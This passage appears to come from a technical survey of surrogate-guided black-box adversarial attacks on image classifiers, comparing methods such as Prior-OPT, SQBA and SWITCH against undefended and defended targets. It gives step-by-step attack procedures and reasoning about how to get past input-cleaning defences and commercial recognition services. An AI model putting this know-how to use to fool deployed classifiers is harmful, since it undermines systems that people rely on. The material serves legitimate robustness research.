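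4. If the target gives z_j the same wrong class as the surrogate, stop. Otherwise add z_j and the target's answer to the training data.
5. Shrink the search region so that the next example must lie within t‖z_j − z_{j−1}‖ of z_j, where t = 0.99, and return to step 2.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions. The surrogate must reproduce the target's answer on every training point, with its top two class probabilities more than 2m apart, for some margin m. Its probabilities must change no faster than a fixed rate G anywhere in the original region, however many times the attacker retrains it. And the attack on the surrogate must succeed in every round, even as the region shrinks.

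The shrinking ensures that successive examples get closer together. By round j, they are at most t^{j−1}ε apart, where ε is the perturbation budget. Once

$$t^{\,j-1}\varepsilon < \frac{m}{G},$$

the surrogate's probabilities can't change enough between z_{j−1} and z_j to change its top class. It must therefore give both the same class. That class is wrong, because the attack on the surrogate succeeded at z_j. But the surrogate reproduces the target's answer at z_{j−1}, so the target must also have misclassified z_{j−1}.

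The guarantee depends almost entirely on the third assumption. If the target classifies every image within the budget correctly, the surrogate learns the correct class for each failed example and, once the region is small enough, gives the correct class throughout it. The attack on the surrogate must then fail, so the three assumptions can't all hold for a robust target. The lemma therefore shows that either the method finds an adversarial example or one of its assumptions fails. It can't show in advance that a given target is vulnerable. According to *Contract And Conquer*, a suitable surrogate can satisfy the assumptions in practice, and the attacker can check them, but a check in one round doesn't guarantee that they hold in the next.

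The number of rounds can also be large. With ε = 0.125, as in the experiments, and made-up values of m = 0.1 and G = 10, the bound requires about 250 rounds. The ImageNet experiments allowed 500 queries per image and used 300 of them for the initial training data, leaving too few for 250 rounds. The reported 100% success rate is therefore an empirical result that the bound doesn't guarantee.

In the label-only attack on ResNet-50, the average ℓ∞ change was 0.153, so some of the successful examples must lie outside the region of radius 0.125 that the lemma covers. GeoDA, the closest competitor by this measure, had a larger average change of 0.180.

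### Changing the surrogate or changing its weight

P-RGF's λ\* changes only how much the search relies on the surrogate. The ensemble weights in BASES likewise change only how much it relies on each of several surrogates. P-BO changes a weight and also adds a correction for the area around its queries. The table compares what each method changes and what that change requires.

| Method | What changes | Queries needed for the change | Kept for the next image |
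|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | Weight | About two per iteration | Nothing |
| P-BO | Weight and a local correction | Ten random ones, then the attack's own | Nothing |
| LeBA | Surrogate's parameters | Only the attack's own | Retrained surrogate |
| Hybrid batch attack | Surrogates' parameters | Only the attack's own | Retrained surrogates |
| *Contract And Conquer* | Surrogate's parameters | About 300 before the first attempt | Nothing |

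A weight is a single number, so a few queries are enough to set it roughly. If P-BO's first ten losses were independent, for example, the typical error in λ would be about 0.3 when the surrogate is poor. But a weight can't improve the direction of the surrogate gradient. If the alignment is zero, reweighting can at best ignore the surrogate, whereas retraining could in principle raise the alignment. Yang and colleagues report queries and success rates but not alignment, so it isn't clear how much LeBA improves the gradient itself. One could measure this on a target with known parameters by comparing its gradients with the surrogate's before and after retraining.

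Retraining carries a greater risk of overfitting. A large network can match 24 measured slopes, or 300 labels, and still have the wrong gradient a short distance away. In *Contract And Conquer*, most of the training points are photographs from a dataset, and even the nearest ones usually lie far outside the perturbation budget. At first, the image under attack may be the only training point inside it. LeBA's results on new images are the best evidence that retraining can do more than memorise. They come from one surrogate and five convolutional targets, all trained on ImageNet, with the surrogate retrained separately for each target.

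Replacing a badly matched surrogate can help more than correcting it. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the hybrid attack of Suya and colleagues reduced AutoZOOM's queries by only 3.8% with three ordinary surrogates, but by 20.5% with two adversarially trained ones.

An attacker could combine retraining and reweighting by retraining the surrogate as LeBA does and also measuring how far to trust it. Running the same attack with each remedy alone, with both, and with neither would show what each contributes, but the existing comparisons also change the underlying search. In the Inception-v3 tests of Yang and colleagues, P-RGF with its adapted weight averaged 973 queries, or 731 with its coarse-grid directions. SimBA++, which adapts neither the weight nor the surrogate, averaged 373. The choice of search made a larger difference there than the 71 queries that LeBA saved by retraining.

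## What changes when the target returns only a label?

Most of the corrections described so far depend on small changes in the target's loss. An attacker who receives only the top class can't see these changes. In the earlier example, the target would return "dog" both before and after the step, so the attacker couldn't compare losses or measure slopes.

The label changes only at the decision boundary. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image that the target already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and move it closer to the original. The attacker can compute the distance between the two images without a query, and one query shows whether the image is still adversarial. To find the boundary on the line between them, the attacker uses binary search, which queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. If the images are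 40 units apart, 12 queries locate the boundary to within 0.01.

Moving straight from the boundary towards the original image restores the correct label, so the attacker first has to move sideways, to a place where the boundary is closer to the original. The surrogate gradient can suggest which way to move. The attacker detects a bad suggestion indirectly, when the target classifies the new image correctly or the boundary is farther from the original in the new direction.

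### Biasing a random walk

The Boundary Attack, which uses no surrogate, takes a random sideways step at a constant distance from the original, then a small step inwards. It keeps the result if the target still misclassifies it. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) sets the inward step to 0.2% of the current distance, so halving the distance takes about 350 accepted steps. The paper's Biased Boundary Attack is designed to get more steps accepted by choosing better sideways directions.

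It computes the surrogate gradient after moving the image slightly towards the original, so that the gradient comes from the non-adversarial side of the boundary. On the adversarial side, the surrogate may already be confident in the wrong class, which can leave its loss with little slope. (The surrogate's boundary may lie somewhere else, so a short move doesn't always avoid this.) The surrogate gradient v usually points away from the original, so the attack removes that part. If s is the unit vector from the original to the current image, the remaining sideways direction is

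$$p = \frac{v-(v^{\top}s)\,s}{\lVert v-(v^{\top}s)\,s\rVert_2}.$$

The attack then mixes p with a random sideways unit vector r:

$$c = (1-w)\,r + w\,p.$$

The attack rescales c to the chosen step length and tests the result on the target. The weight w sets how strongly the surrogate influences the walk, from not at all at w = 0 to fully determining the direction of the sideways step at w = 1. Brunner and colleagues found that values up to 0.5 generally worked well.

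A bad surrogate can waste queries but can't undo progress, because the attack discards any step that restores the correct label. The samples also still cover the whole space of sideways directions, because r can point anywhere. Brunner and colleagues therefore expect a poor surrogate only to slow the attack down, whereas it would make a transfer attack fail completely.

The second protection weakens in high dimensions. Suppose that p has an alignment of −0.02 with the target's uphill direction on an Inception-v3 image. A uniformly random r typically has an alignment of about 0.002 in magnitude. At w = 0.5, r would need an alignment above 0.02, ten times the typical size, to outweigh p, so practically every sample would point downhill. At w = 0.1, about one sample in eight would still point uphill. Low-frequency noise varies in far fewer dimensions, so large random alignments are more common.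 But the attack never tries −p and cannot measure whether w is too high, so the attacker has to set w by hand, based on how well they expect the surrogate to transfer.

Brunner and colleagues tested the attack on an Inception-v3 network, using Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate and 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class. An attack succeeded if it brought the ℓ2 distance below 25.89. They also tried two other biases, low-frequency noise and a mask that concentrates changes where the current image differs most from the original. The table gives success rates within 15,000 queries.

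| Other biases in use | Without surrogate | With surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 38% |
| Mask | 44% | 49% |
| Low-frequency noise | 57% | 60% |
| Both | 80% | 85% |

The surrogate adds 3 to 5 percentage points in every row, much less than low-frequency noise does. With both other biases, it barely changed the median number of queries (5,432, compared with 5,485), and the success rate at 10,000 queries was slightly lower with it (69%, compared with 72%). The surrogate was a poor match (a direct transfer attack from it succeeded on only 9% of the images), so any benefit from it is mildly encouraging.

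A better surrogate helped more in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, where attacks had 1,000 queries per image against the five strongest submitted models. Low-frequency noise reduced the median ℓ2 distance of the targeted attack from 20.2 to 15.1. Adding gradients from two ResNets, one of them adversarially trained, with w = 0.5 reduced it further to 9.5. The attack came second in the targeted track.

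### Distance along a ray

Other label-only attacks search over directions from the original image. For a direction θ, define the ray distance R(θ) as the shortest distance along θ at which the target misclassifies the image:

$$R(\theta) = \inf\left\{\lambda>0 : \text{the target misclassifies } x+\lambda\,\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert_2}\right\}.$$

In a targeted attack, the image must reach the chosen class instead. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes R(θ) as g(θ), but this report uses g for the true gradient. R(θ) usually changes smoothly as the ray turns, so the attacker can minimise it by gradient descent even though the label changes abruptly.

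The gradient of R is closely related to g. If θ has unit length and g is the gradient of the target's margin loss where the ray meets the boundary, the formula that Ma and colleagues prove amounts to

$$\nabla R(\theta) = -\,R(\theta)\,\frac{g-(\theta^{\top}g)\,\theta}{\theta^{\top}g}.$$

The numerator is the component of the true gradient g perpendicular to the ray. Reducing R therefore means turning the ray towards this component, which the projected gradient p approximates in the Biased Boundary Attack.

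To get the surrogate's gradient, the attacker finds where the same ray crosses the surrogate's boundary and differentiates the surrogate's margin there. This uses no queries to the target. In targeted attacks, the ray may never reach the chosen class on the surrogate. Ma and colleagues then substitute another class that the ray reaches, so the surrogate's gradient may guide the search towards a different class from the one the attacker wants.

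### Signs for random directions, slopes for surrogates

Measuring a slope of R takes a binary search to locate the boundary along a slightly turned ray, but finding only the slope's sign takes one query. The attacker turns the ray by a small amount σ along u and queries the target at the old distance R(θ). If the label is still correct, the boundary must be farther away in the new direction, so R has risen. If the target misclassifies the image, R has fallen or stayed the same. Sign-OPT, an attack without a surrogate, adds up many random directions, each multiplied by its sign.

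Signs lose surprisingly little for random directions. Ma and colleagues show that with q perpendicular random directions, the expected squared alignment between the Sign-OPT estimate and the true gradient of R is

$$\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right).$$

Exact slopes would give a squared alignment of q/D, and using only their signs keeps about 64% of that when q is large. The slopes along the random directions are similar in size, so weighting them equally is a reasonable approximation.

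A surrogate direction may be far better or far worse than a random one, so its sign is much less useful for deciding how much weight to give it. Ma and colleagues compare two ways of including it. Prior-Sign-OPT measures only its sign and gives it the same weight as each random direction, while Prior-OPT measures the slope along the surrogate direction.

1. Compute the surrogate gradient of the ray distance, and make q − 1 random directions perpendicular to it and to one another.
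2. Use one query to find the sign of the slope along each random direction, and combine the signed directions into a single direction.
3. Use a binary search to measure the slope along the surrogate direction, and another to measure it along the combined random direction.
4. Weight each of the two directions by its slope and add them. Step against the result, choosing the step length by a line search.

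This approximates the score-based projection estimator while measuring only two slopes precisely, so the attacker again doesn't have to choose a weight. The next table gives the expected squared alignment, calculated from the formulas for a CIFAR-sized image and q = 200. Here α is the alignment between the surrogate's and the target's ray-distance gradients. The calculation assumes 15 queries per binary search and leaves out the line search.

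| Estimate | Queries | α = 0.05 | α = 0.108 | α = 0.235 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 200 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 200 | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Prior-OPT | 229 | 4.4% | 5.3% | 9.4% | 51.1% |
| All slopes measured | 3,000 | 6.7% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 52.3% |

Prior-Sign-OPT gains little because the surrogate is only one of 200 equally weighted directions. With an excellent surrogate, it does worse than Sign-OPT, because the surrogate already captures most of the gradient and the random directions mostly add noise. Prior-OPT avoids this but uses about 15% more queries. Measuring every slope would improve the estimate further, but it would take 13 times as many queries as Prior-OPT.

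### Good, weak and multiple surrogates

On ImageNet, Prior-OPT worked very well when the surrogate was closely related to the target. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-101 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Prior-OPT's mean ℓ2 distance after 2,000 queries was 7.1, compared with 18.7 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 21.2 for Sign-OPT. After 10,000 queries, the distances were 2.2, 3.0 and 4.8, respectively.

ResNet-50 was a much weaker guide to a plain vision transformer. Prior-OPT was ahead of Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries (22.7 compared with 25.3) but behind after 10,000 (5.2 compared with 4.6). According to Ma and colleagues, Prior-OPT should give the better estimate at this image size when α exceeds about 0.002. Counting the extra queries, as in the table, raises that threshold to about 0.011 if progress is proportional to squared alignment.

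The problem is larger in targeted attacks. Against Inception-v4, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, Prior-OPT had a smaller mean distance than Sign-OPT after 5,000 queries (33.5 compared with 42.9). By 20,000 queries it had fallen behind (19.8 compared with 16.3), while Prior-Sign-OPT had reached 11.7. Ma and colleagues suggest that binary searches are inefficient when α is small. That is probably only part of the explanation, because between 10,000 and 20,000 queries the distance fell by 22% with Prior-OPT and 41% with Sign-OPT, and 15% more queries per iteration can't account for that difference.

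Measurement error may be another cause. The attacker divides the change in boundary distance by σ, so if σ were 0.01, for example, an error of 0.001 in the distance would become an error of 0.1 in the slope. A useless surrogate can then get a large weight by accident. Prior-Sign-OPT limits the damage because it gives the surrogate the same small weight whatever the measurement. Comparing the measured slopes with the true ones on a target with known parameters would test this explanation.

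Using more surrogates generally helps, though the published experiments vary both the number of surrogates and how well they match the target. Against a Swin Transformer, the mean distance after 10,000 untargeted queries was 9.9 without a surrogate, 9.6 with ResNet-50, and 4.9 with ResNet-50 and ConViT, a transformer with some convolutional features. ConViT alone reached 5.6, so most of the improvement over ResNet-50 alone came from having a better surrogate. Adding three more transformers reduced the distance to 2.6, which suggests that the surrogates' gradients don't all have the same errors.

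Surrogates can help even when they were trained differently from the target. Ma and colleagues attacked a CLIP model set up as a 1,000-class classifier, using surrogates trained on ImageNet labels. Within 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images, Prior-OPT with ResNet-50 on 51.4%, and Prior-OPT with five surrogates on 89.8%. The test used only images that all five surrogates classified correctly, which may have favoured images on which the models agree.

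The improvements are less consistent under the ℓ∞ norm. Ma and colleagues write that their attacks surpass Sign-OPT there too, but the results in their table don't support this for every target. On the plain vision transformer, Prior-OPT with two surrogates had a smaller mean distance than Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries (0.217 versus 0.302) but a larger one after 10,000 (0.106 versus 0.064).

### Detecting a poor surrogate from progress

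Prior-OPT tests the surrogate direction at every iteration. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, by Park, Miller and McLaughlin, introduces SQBA, which instead follows surrogate gradients until progress stalls. SQBA starts with an adversarial example made on the surrogate. It then computes surrogate gradients at several points between the original image and that example, and chooses the gradient that moves the image closest to the original while keeping it adversarial.

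Park and colleagues measured the angle between surrogate gradients and the line from the original image to the adversarial example, using 500 images from each of two datasets. The gradients were almost parallel to the line near the original, but nearly perpendicular to it by about a fifth of the way along. SQBA therefore uses only gradients from there onwards. This choice of points largely replaces the projection used in the Biased Boundary Attack.

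After choosing a gradient, SQBA runs a line search for the step length. It treats a short step as a sign that the surrogate gradient has reached a local minimum, and switches to a gradient estimated from random directions and their labels. This check needs no extra queries, because the attack runs the line search anyway. But a short step doesn't necessarily mean that the surrogate is wrong, since the boundary may curve sharply or the image may already be close to the best available. SQBA also uses only one of the two gradients at a time, so it can't combine them when the surrogate is only moderately useful.

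SQBA is strongest when very few queries are allowed. The next table gives success rates for untargeted attacks that may change the image by at most 10% of its ℓ2 norm. SQBA takes its random estimate from HSJA, an attack that uses no surrogate.

| Target | Surrogate | SQBA, 100 queries | HSJA, 100 queries | SQBA, 1,000 queries | HSJA, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-v2 | 38.4% | 1.2% | 82.0% | 60.5% |
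| MobileNet-v2, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 72.0% | 3.9% | 97.6% | 85.6% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 65.5% | 2.2% | 80.9% | 40.8% |
| EfficientNet-b3, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 33.8% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 24.6% |

Much of the advantage at 100 queries probably comes from starting with a transferred example. Park and colleagues acknowledge that SQBA still performs worse when the surrogate's gradients disagree with the target's. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues found that SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT performed best among the attacks they compared, ahead of Prior-OPT.

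The Dispersed Sampling Attack, described in *Transferability of White-box Perturbations* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024), detects poor surrogates by how often their finished examples fail to fool the target. It adds noise to the original image, runs an ordinary gradient attack on one surrogate from that noisy start, and queries the target with the result. The noise changes the gradients, so each run produces a different perturbation. When an example fools the target, the attack lowers the upper limit on the size of later perturbations and becomes more likely to choose surrogates whose examples transfer.

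Varying the noise helps, but not enough to make up for a poor surrogate. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate for VGG-16 on ImageNet, one attempt fooled the target on 49.7% of images, and up to five noisy attempts fooled it on 65.1%. If the attempts had been independent, five would have fooled it on about 97%. The failures therefore tend to recur on the same images, which is a good reason to change surrogates as well as noise.

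This feedback is coarse, because a failed example doesn't show whether the direction was wrong or the perturbation slightly too small. With only one surrogate, the attack has no alternative to choose. It depends on at least one surrogate transferring because, unlike SQBA, it doesn't fall back on random directions measured on the target. Relying on transfer was apparently enough on four commercial image-recognition services, where Shen and colleagues report success on about 90% of images with an average of 200 queries.

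### What the surrogate adds

SurFree, a 2021 attack, searches among low-frequency patterns and needs no surrogate or gradient estimate. SurFree and Sign-OPT are useful baselines for the hybrid attacks. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances (lower is better) after 2,000 and 10,000 queries in the untargeted ImageNet tests of Ma and colleagues. "ViT" is the plain vision transformer.

| Attack | Inception-v4, surrogate Inception-ResNet-v2 | ViT, surrogate ResNet-50 | ViT, surrogate ConViT |
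|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree (no surrogate) | 38.5, 13.8 | 19.0, 6.3 | 19.0, 6.3 |
| Sign-OPT (no surrogate) | 48.2, 8.8 | 25.3, 4.6 | 25.3, 4.6 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 28.4, 14.2 | 20.1, 9.6 | 16.2, 8.6 |
| SQBA | 19.0, 7.4 | 14.0, 5.2 | 9.8, 4.5 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 42.4, 5.8 | 28.0, 4.9 | 24.6, 4.3 |
| Prior-OPT | 18.1, 4.0 | 22.7, 5.2 | 11.7, 3.8 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate for the vision transformer, SQBA is the only hybrid attack in the table that beats SurFree after 2,000 queries, and none beats Sign-OPT after 10,000. With ConViT as the surrogate, Prior-OPT beats SurFree and Sign-OPT at both query counts. The Biased Boundary Attack does worse than the tests in its original paper might suggest, but Ma and colleagues ran it without low-frequency noise or the mask and fixed w at 0.3.

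The surrogate helps partly by providing a better starting point. On ResNet-101, starting Prior-OPT from an adversarial example made on ResNet-50 reduced the mean distance after 1,000 queries from 18.4 to 4.9. After 10,000 queries, the starting point hardly mattered (2.1 compared with 2.2). For the Biased Boundary Attack, the transferred starting point still reduced the distance from 7.3 to 4.0 at that point. An attacker with very few queries may therefore gain more from one transferred example than from any method of steering the search afterwards.

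A surrogate-free attack can also save queries by comparing two directions without finding the boundary along either, as Wang, Zuo and colleagues do in *ADBA*. They query the target at the same distance along both directions. If it misclassifies only one of the two images, the boundary is closer in that image's direction. If it misclassifies both or neither, they change the distance and try again.

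Wang and colleagues use the typical distribution of boundary distances to choose a distance at which each direction is about equally likely to succeed or fail. If the two outcomes are independent, there is a 50% chance that exactly one direction succeeds. Separating a pair then takes two attempts on average, with two queries each, for a total of four. Locating both boundaries to within 0.001 on a range from 0 to 1 would take about 20 queries. The comparison is used in an ℓ∞ attack that flips the sign of blocks of pixel changes, so the reduction in queries doesn't carry over directly to the ℓ2 results above.

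The same comparison could test a surrogate-derived direction against a random one using about four queries. It would show which direction is better but not by how much, so an attack could use it to decide whether to follow the surrogate, but not to calculate the weights that Prior-OPT uses. None of the hybrid attacks described here includes such a test.

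## Do the gains hold against defended and newer targets, and in fair comparisons?

Most of the results so far come from tests on undefended classifiers, usually run by the researchers who designed the winning attack. A surrogate gradient may help less if the target cleans its inputs, was trained to resist attacks, or has an architecture or training data that outsiders don't know. Some of the reported gains also shrink when the competing attacks use equally good settings.

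### Defences that clean the image

Around 2018, many proposed defences altered each image before classifying it, to try to remove the attacker's small changes while preserving the picture. Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF, which biases its random search directions towards the surrogate gradient, against three of these defences: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail; randomization, which resizes and pads the image at random; and a guided denoiser, which is a network trained to remove adversarial noise. The table gives success rates within 10,000 queries. In the "coarse grid" rows, the random directions vary smoothly across the image.

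| Attack | JPEG compression | Randomization | Guided denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 41.5% | 19.5% | 50.3% |
| P-RGF | 61.4% | 60.4% | 51.4% |
| RGF, coarse grid | 70.4% | 54.9% | 83.7% |
| P-RGF, coarse grid | 81.1% | 82.3% | 89.6% |

The surrogate added 41 percentage points against randomization, 20 against JPEG compression and only 1 against the denoiser. Against JPEG and the denoiser, the coarse grid alone helped more than the surrogate alone, probably because smooth changes survive compression and denoising better than pixel-by-pixel noise. Adding the surrogate to the grid still gained 6 to 27 points. Cheng and colleagues used a smoothed surrogate gradient in these tests because it works better against defences, so part of the gain comes from choosing a gradient that suits defended targets.

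*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* tests SWITCH, which reverses a surrogate step that fails, against three defences built around a ResNet-50. ComDefend compresses the image with one network and reconstructs it with another, Feature Distillation is a form of compression adapted to neural networks, and the third defence is ordinary JPEG compression. The images come from TinyImageNet, the surrogate is a ResNet-101, and each pixel value can change by at most 8 brightness levels. The last three attacks in the table use no surrogate.

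| Attack | ComDefend | Feature Distillation | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 31.3% | 10.2% | 3.2% |
| P-RGF | 37.3% | 25.2% | 10.2% |
| Surrogate gradient, no reversal | 55.9% | 40.0% | 45.8% |
| SWITCH | 92.5% | 93.2% | 80.0% |
| SWITCH-RGF | 74.7% | 69.7% | 43.6% |
| Parsimonious | 83.9% | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| SignHunter | 87.6% | 40.3% | 99.5% |
| Square Attack | 36.1% | 99.5% | 97.9% |

Falling back on an RGF estimate usually raised SWITCH's success rate on undefended targets, but lowered it by 18 to 36 percentage points on these defended targets. If both surrogate steps fail every time, SWITCH-RGF uses more than 50 queries per iteration and can make fewer than 200 steps within the 10,000-query limit, while SWITCH can make about 5,000. The extra steps help more than an RGF estimate that gives almost no useful direction.

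A surrogate wasn't necessary for a high success rate, however. Parsimonious, which uses no surrogate and searches over patterns that change every pixel value up or down by the full amount allowed, never fell below 83.9%, while SWITCH fell to 80.0% against JPEG. SWITCH had the highest success rate only against ComDefend.

P-RGF succeeded against JPEG compression 61.4% of the time in one paper and 10.2% in the other. The datasets, norms and budgets all differ, and Ma and colleagues don't mention smoothing the surrogate gradient. A success rate against JPEG compression therefore means little without the rest of the set-up.

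### Why tiny measurements fail where full steps work

Ma and colleagues suggest that RGF fails here because of obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. Two simple mechanisms could have this effect.

The first is rounding in JPEG compression, which splits the image into small blocks, converts each block into frequencies and rounds their strengths. A change too small to alter any rounded value disappears, so the measured slope is zero. Cheng and colleagues used probes that change a typical pixel value by only a fortieth of a brightness level. A SWITCH step on TinyImageNet changes each value by about three quarters of a level, so much more of it is likely to survive. Some of Cheng and colleagues' probes must also have survived, because RGF still succeeded on 41.5% of images.

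The second is noise. If the target resizes the image at random, the same image gets a slightly different loss each time. A measurement is useful only if the change it causes is larger than this variation. To first order, the typical size of the change is

$$\frac{\sigma\lVert g\rVert_2}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad \sigma\,|\alpha|\,\lVert g\rVert_2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta\,|\alpha|\,\lVert g\rVert_2$$

for a probe in a random direction, a probe along the surrogate gradient and a full step along the surrogate gradient, respectively.

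Take the probe length and step size that Cheng and colleagues used for Inception-v3, about 0.052 and 2, and suppose that ‖g‖ = 2 and α = 0.1. The three changes are then about 0.0002, 0.01 and 0.4. If random resizing typically shifts the difference between two losses by 0.005, it completely drowns the random probe. The probe along the surrogate gradient is twice the size of the noise, and the full step is 80 times the size. (Curvature would change the last figure.)

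Noise of this size would also distort how P-RGF sets its weight. P-RGF estimates ‖g‖ from random probes, and the noise would raise that estimate from 2 to about 50, which would lower the estimated alignment from 0.1 to about 0.004. P-RGF would then make 50 nearly useless random measurements at a point where it should follow the surrogate alone. The attacker could detect the noise by repeating a few queries on the same image, and then use longer probes.

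A surrogate can be a better guide than the target's own gradient. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses, with some guesses made at random. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a PGD attack that used the network's true gradient to 56%, from 5% with ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 2 to 3%. The new networks' gradients were smaller and changed direction erratically, so they guided PGD poorly.

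Adversarial examples made on ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture still transferred well and significantly lowered the new networks' accuracy. Alignment with the target's true gradient is a poor guide to a surrogate's value here, because that gradient is itself misleading. A method that weights the surrogate by its measured slope could therefore give it too little weight, even though it is the better guide. Zou and colleagues tested transfer and query attacks separately, so they don't show whether a hybrid attack has this problem.

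### Adversarially trained targets

Adversarial training is a harder test because it changes the classifier itself. Lord and colleagues tested GFCS, their attack that tries surrogate loss gradients first, on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 with four surrogates and 800 images, and it was the most efficient of the attacks they compared. But the target's creators had trained it only on single-step attacks and had already acknowledged that iterative attacks using the true gradient could defeat it. Suya and colleagues' batch attack saved few queries when it used ordinary surrogates against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

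More recently, Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, tuned classifiers to resist both transfer and query attacks by varying ordinary training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network. They attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers with examples made on ten surrogates and, separately, with Square Attack limited to 500 queries. Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels. The table gives the target's accuracy, so higher numbers mean a stronger defence. The figures for adversarial training come from adding published differences to the tuned results.

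| Target | Unaltered images | After transfer attack | After Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, default learning rate | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| One network, very low learning rate | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| One network, tuned for both attacks | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Five networks on separate data, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Lowering the learning rate made the network much harder to attack by transfer but easier to attack by queries. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to a less smooth loss surface, whose gradients agree less with those of typical surrogates but where a smaller change to the input crosses the decision boundary.

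Their theory supports the first half of this explanation less well than their experiments do. The theory gives an upper bound on the probability of transfer, but in the published formula, a less smooth target raises that bound, all else being equal. The bound falls only if the gradients' similarity or size drops enough to compensate. They did measure a drop in similarity, so the explanation may still be right.

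Zimmer and Karame tune for the worse of the two accuracies, but a hybrid attacker could exploit both weaknesses and push accuracy lower. Suppose an attacker tries the transfer attack on each image, then Square Attack if that fails. If both tests used the same images, the table implies that accuracy after both attacks would be between 0% and 30% for the tuned single network, 19% and 44% for the five networks, and 51% and 68% for the adversarially trained model. A hybrid that used the surrogates to guide its queries might succeed even more often.

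Adversarial training therefore remains the strongest of these defences, although training one model can take up to 40 hours on a graphics processor. Zou and colleagues found that combining it with their reward-based training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under a strong gradient attack from 24.87% with adversarial training alone to 36.27%. The combination also did best against the transfer and query attacks they ran. Neither of these papers tests a hybrid attack, so it is still unclear whether surrogate guidance saves many queries against well-trained robust models.

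### Square Attack needs no surrogate

A good random search is the obvious alternative to a hybrid attack, because the attacker doesn't have to find or train a surrogate. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 black-box attacks, describe one such search, Square Attack. Under the ℓ∞ norm, it first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each at the largest change allowed, up or down. It then picks a square at a random position, sets the changes inside it to plus or minus that maximum, and queries the target. If the target's loss improves, it keeps the square.

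Every query in this attack tests a perturbation of the maximum allowed size. The attack doesn't use finite differences, which may explain why its success rate was 97.9% against JPEG and 99.5% against Feature Distillation, while RGF mostly failed.

Ma and colleagues compared SWITCH with Square Attack in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on four CIFAR-100 classifiers. Each cell gives SWITCH's result first and Square Attack's second. In the last two columns, each failed image counts as 10,000 queries.

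| Target | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all images | Median queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet-272 | 93.4%, 100% | 145, 76 | 793, 76 | 5, 17 |
| GDAS | 97.5%, 100% | 64, 57 | 311, 57 | 3, 19 |
| WRN-28 | 93.5%, 100% | 109, 150 | 747, 150 | 4, 46 |
| WRN-40 | 94.3%, 99.8% | 91, 162 | 652, 182 | 4, 37 |

SWITCH usually needs only a few queries because one or two surrogate steps are enough on most images. Square Attack needs more queries on easy images but almost never fails. SWITCH is the better choice for an attacker limited to ten queries, while Square Attack is probably better with a limit of a thousand. An attacker could also easily try SWITCH for ten queries and then continue with Square Attack from the best image found.

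In targeted ℓ2 attacks, however, SWITCH-RGF succeeded more often than Square Attack and averaged fewer queries on all 11 target models that Ma and colleagues tested, counting failures as before. Against WRN-28 on CIFAR-100, for example, it succeeded on 97.8% of images with an average of 1,926 queries, compared with 87.4% and 3,088 for Square Attack. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, Square Attack had the higher success rate on all 11 models.

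Part of the reason may be that the two norms limit the attacker differently. Under ℓ∞, changing one pixel by the full amount doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker only has to find a good pattern of increases and decreases. Under ℓ2, every change uses up some of a shared budget, so knowing which pixels matter helps more. A targeted attack also has to reach one specific class, and random squares rarely move the image toward it. But the tests never compare untargeted and targeted attacks under both norms with everything else equal, so they can't separate the effect of the norm from the effect of targeting.

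### Averages over successes

In the WRN-28 row above, whether SWITCH looks better depends on the measure. It looks better by the average over successful attacks (109 compared with 150), much worse when failures are included (747 compared with 150) and better again by the median (4 compared with 46). The first average is the most misleading because an attack can improve it by failing on every hard image.

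Against ComDefend, Square Attack had the lowest average query count over successful attacks in the comparison, 57, but it failed on 64% of the images. If each failure is counted as 10,000 queries, its average rises to about 6,400, while SWITCH's rises from 365 to about 1,090. Counting failures also changes the results of Cheng and colleagues on the guided denoiser. P-RGF's average was 20% lower than RGF's over successes, but only about 6% lower with failures included.

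Counting each failure as 10,000 queries is also somewhat arbitrary, because a higher limit would make failures look worse. Lord and colleagues report medians, arguing that means are inappropriate when a few images take far more queries than the rest. But a median doesn't reflect how many queries the hardest half of the images take, so removing the fallback from GFCS left their medians unchanged even though many more attacks failed. Both papers also plot the success rate against the number of queries, which avoids having to choose a single summary.

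### Settings can matter more than the method

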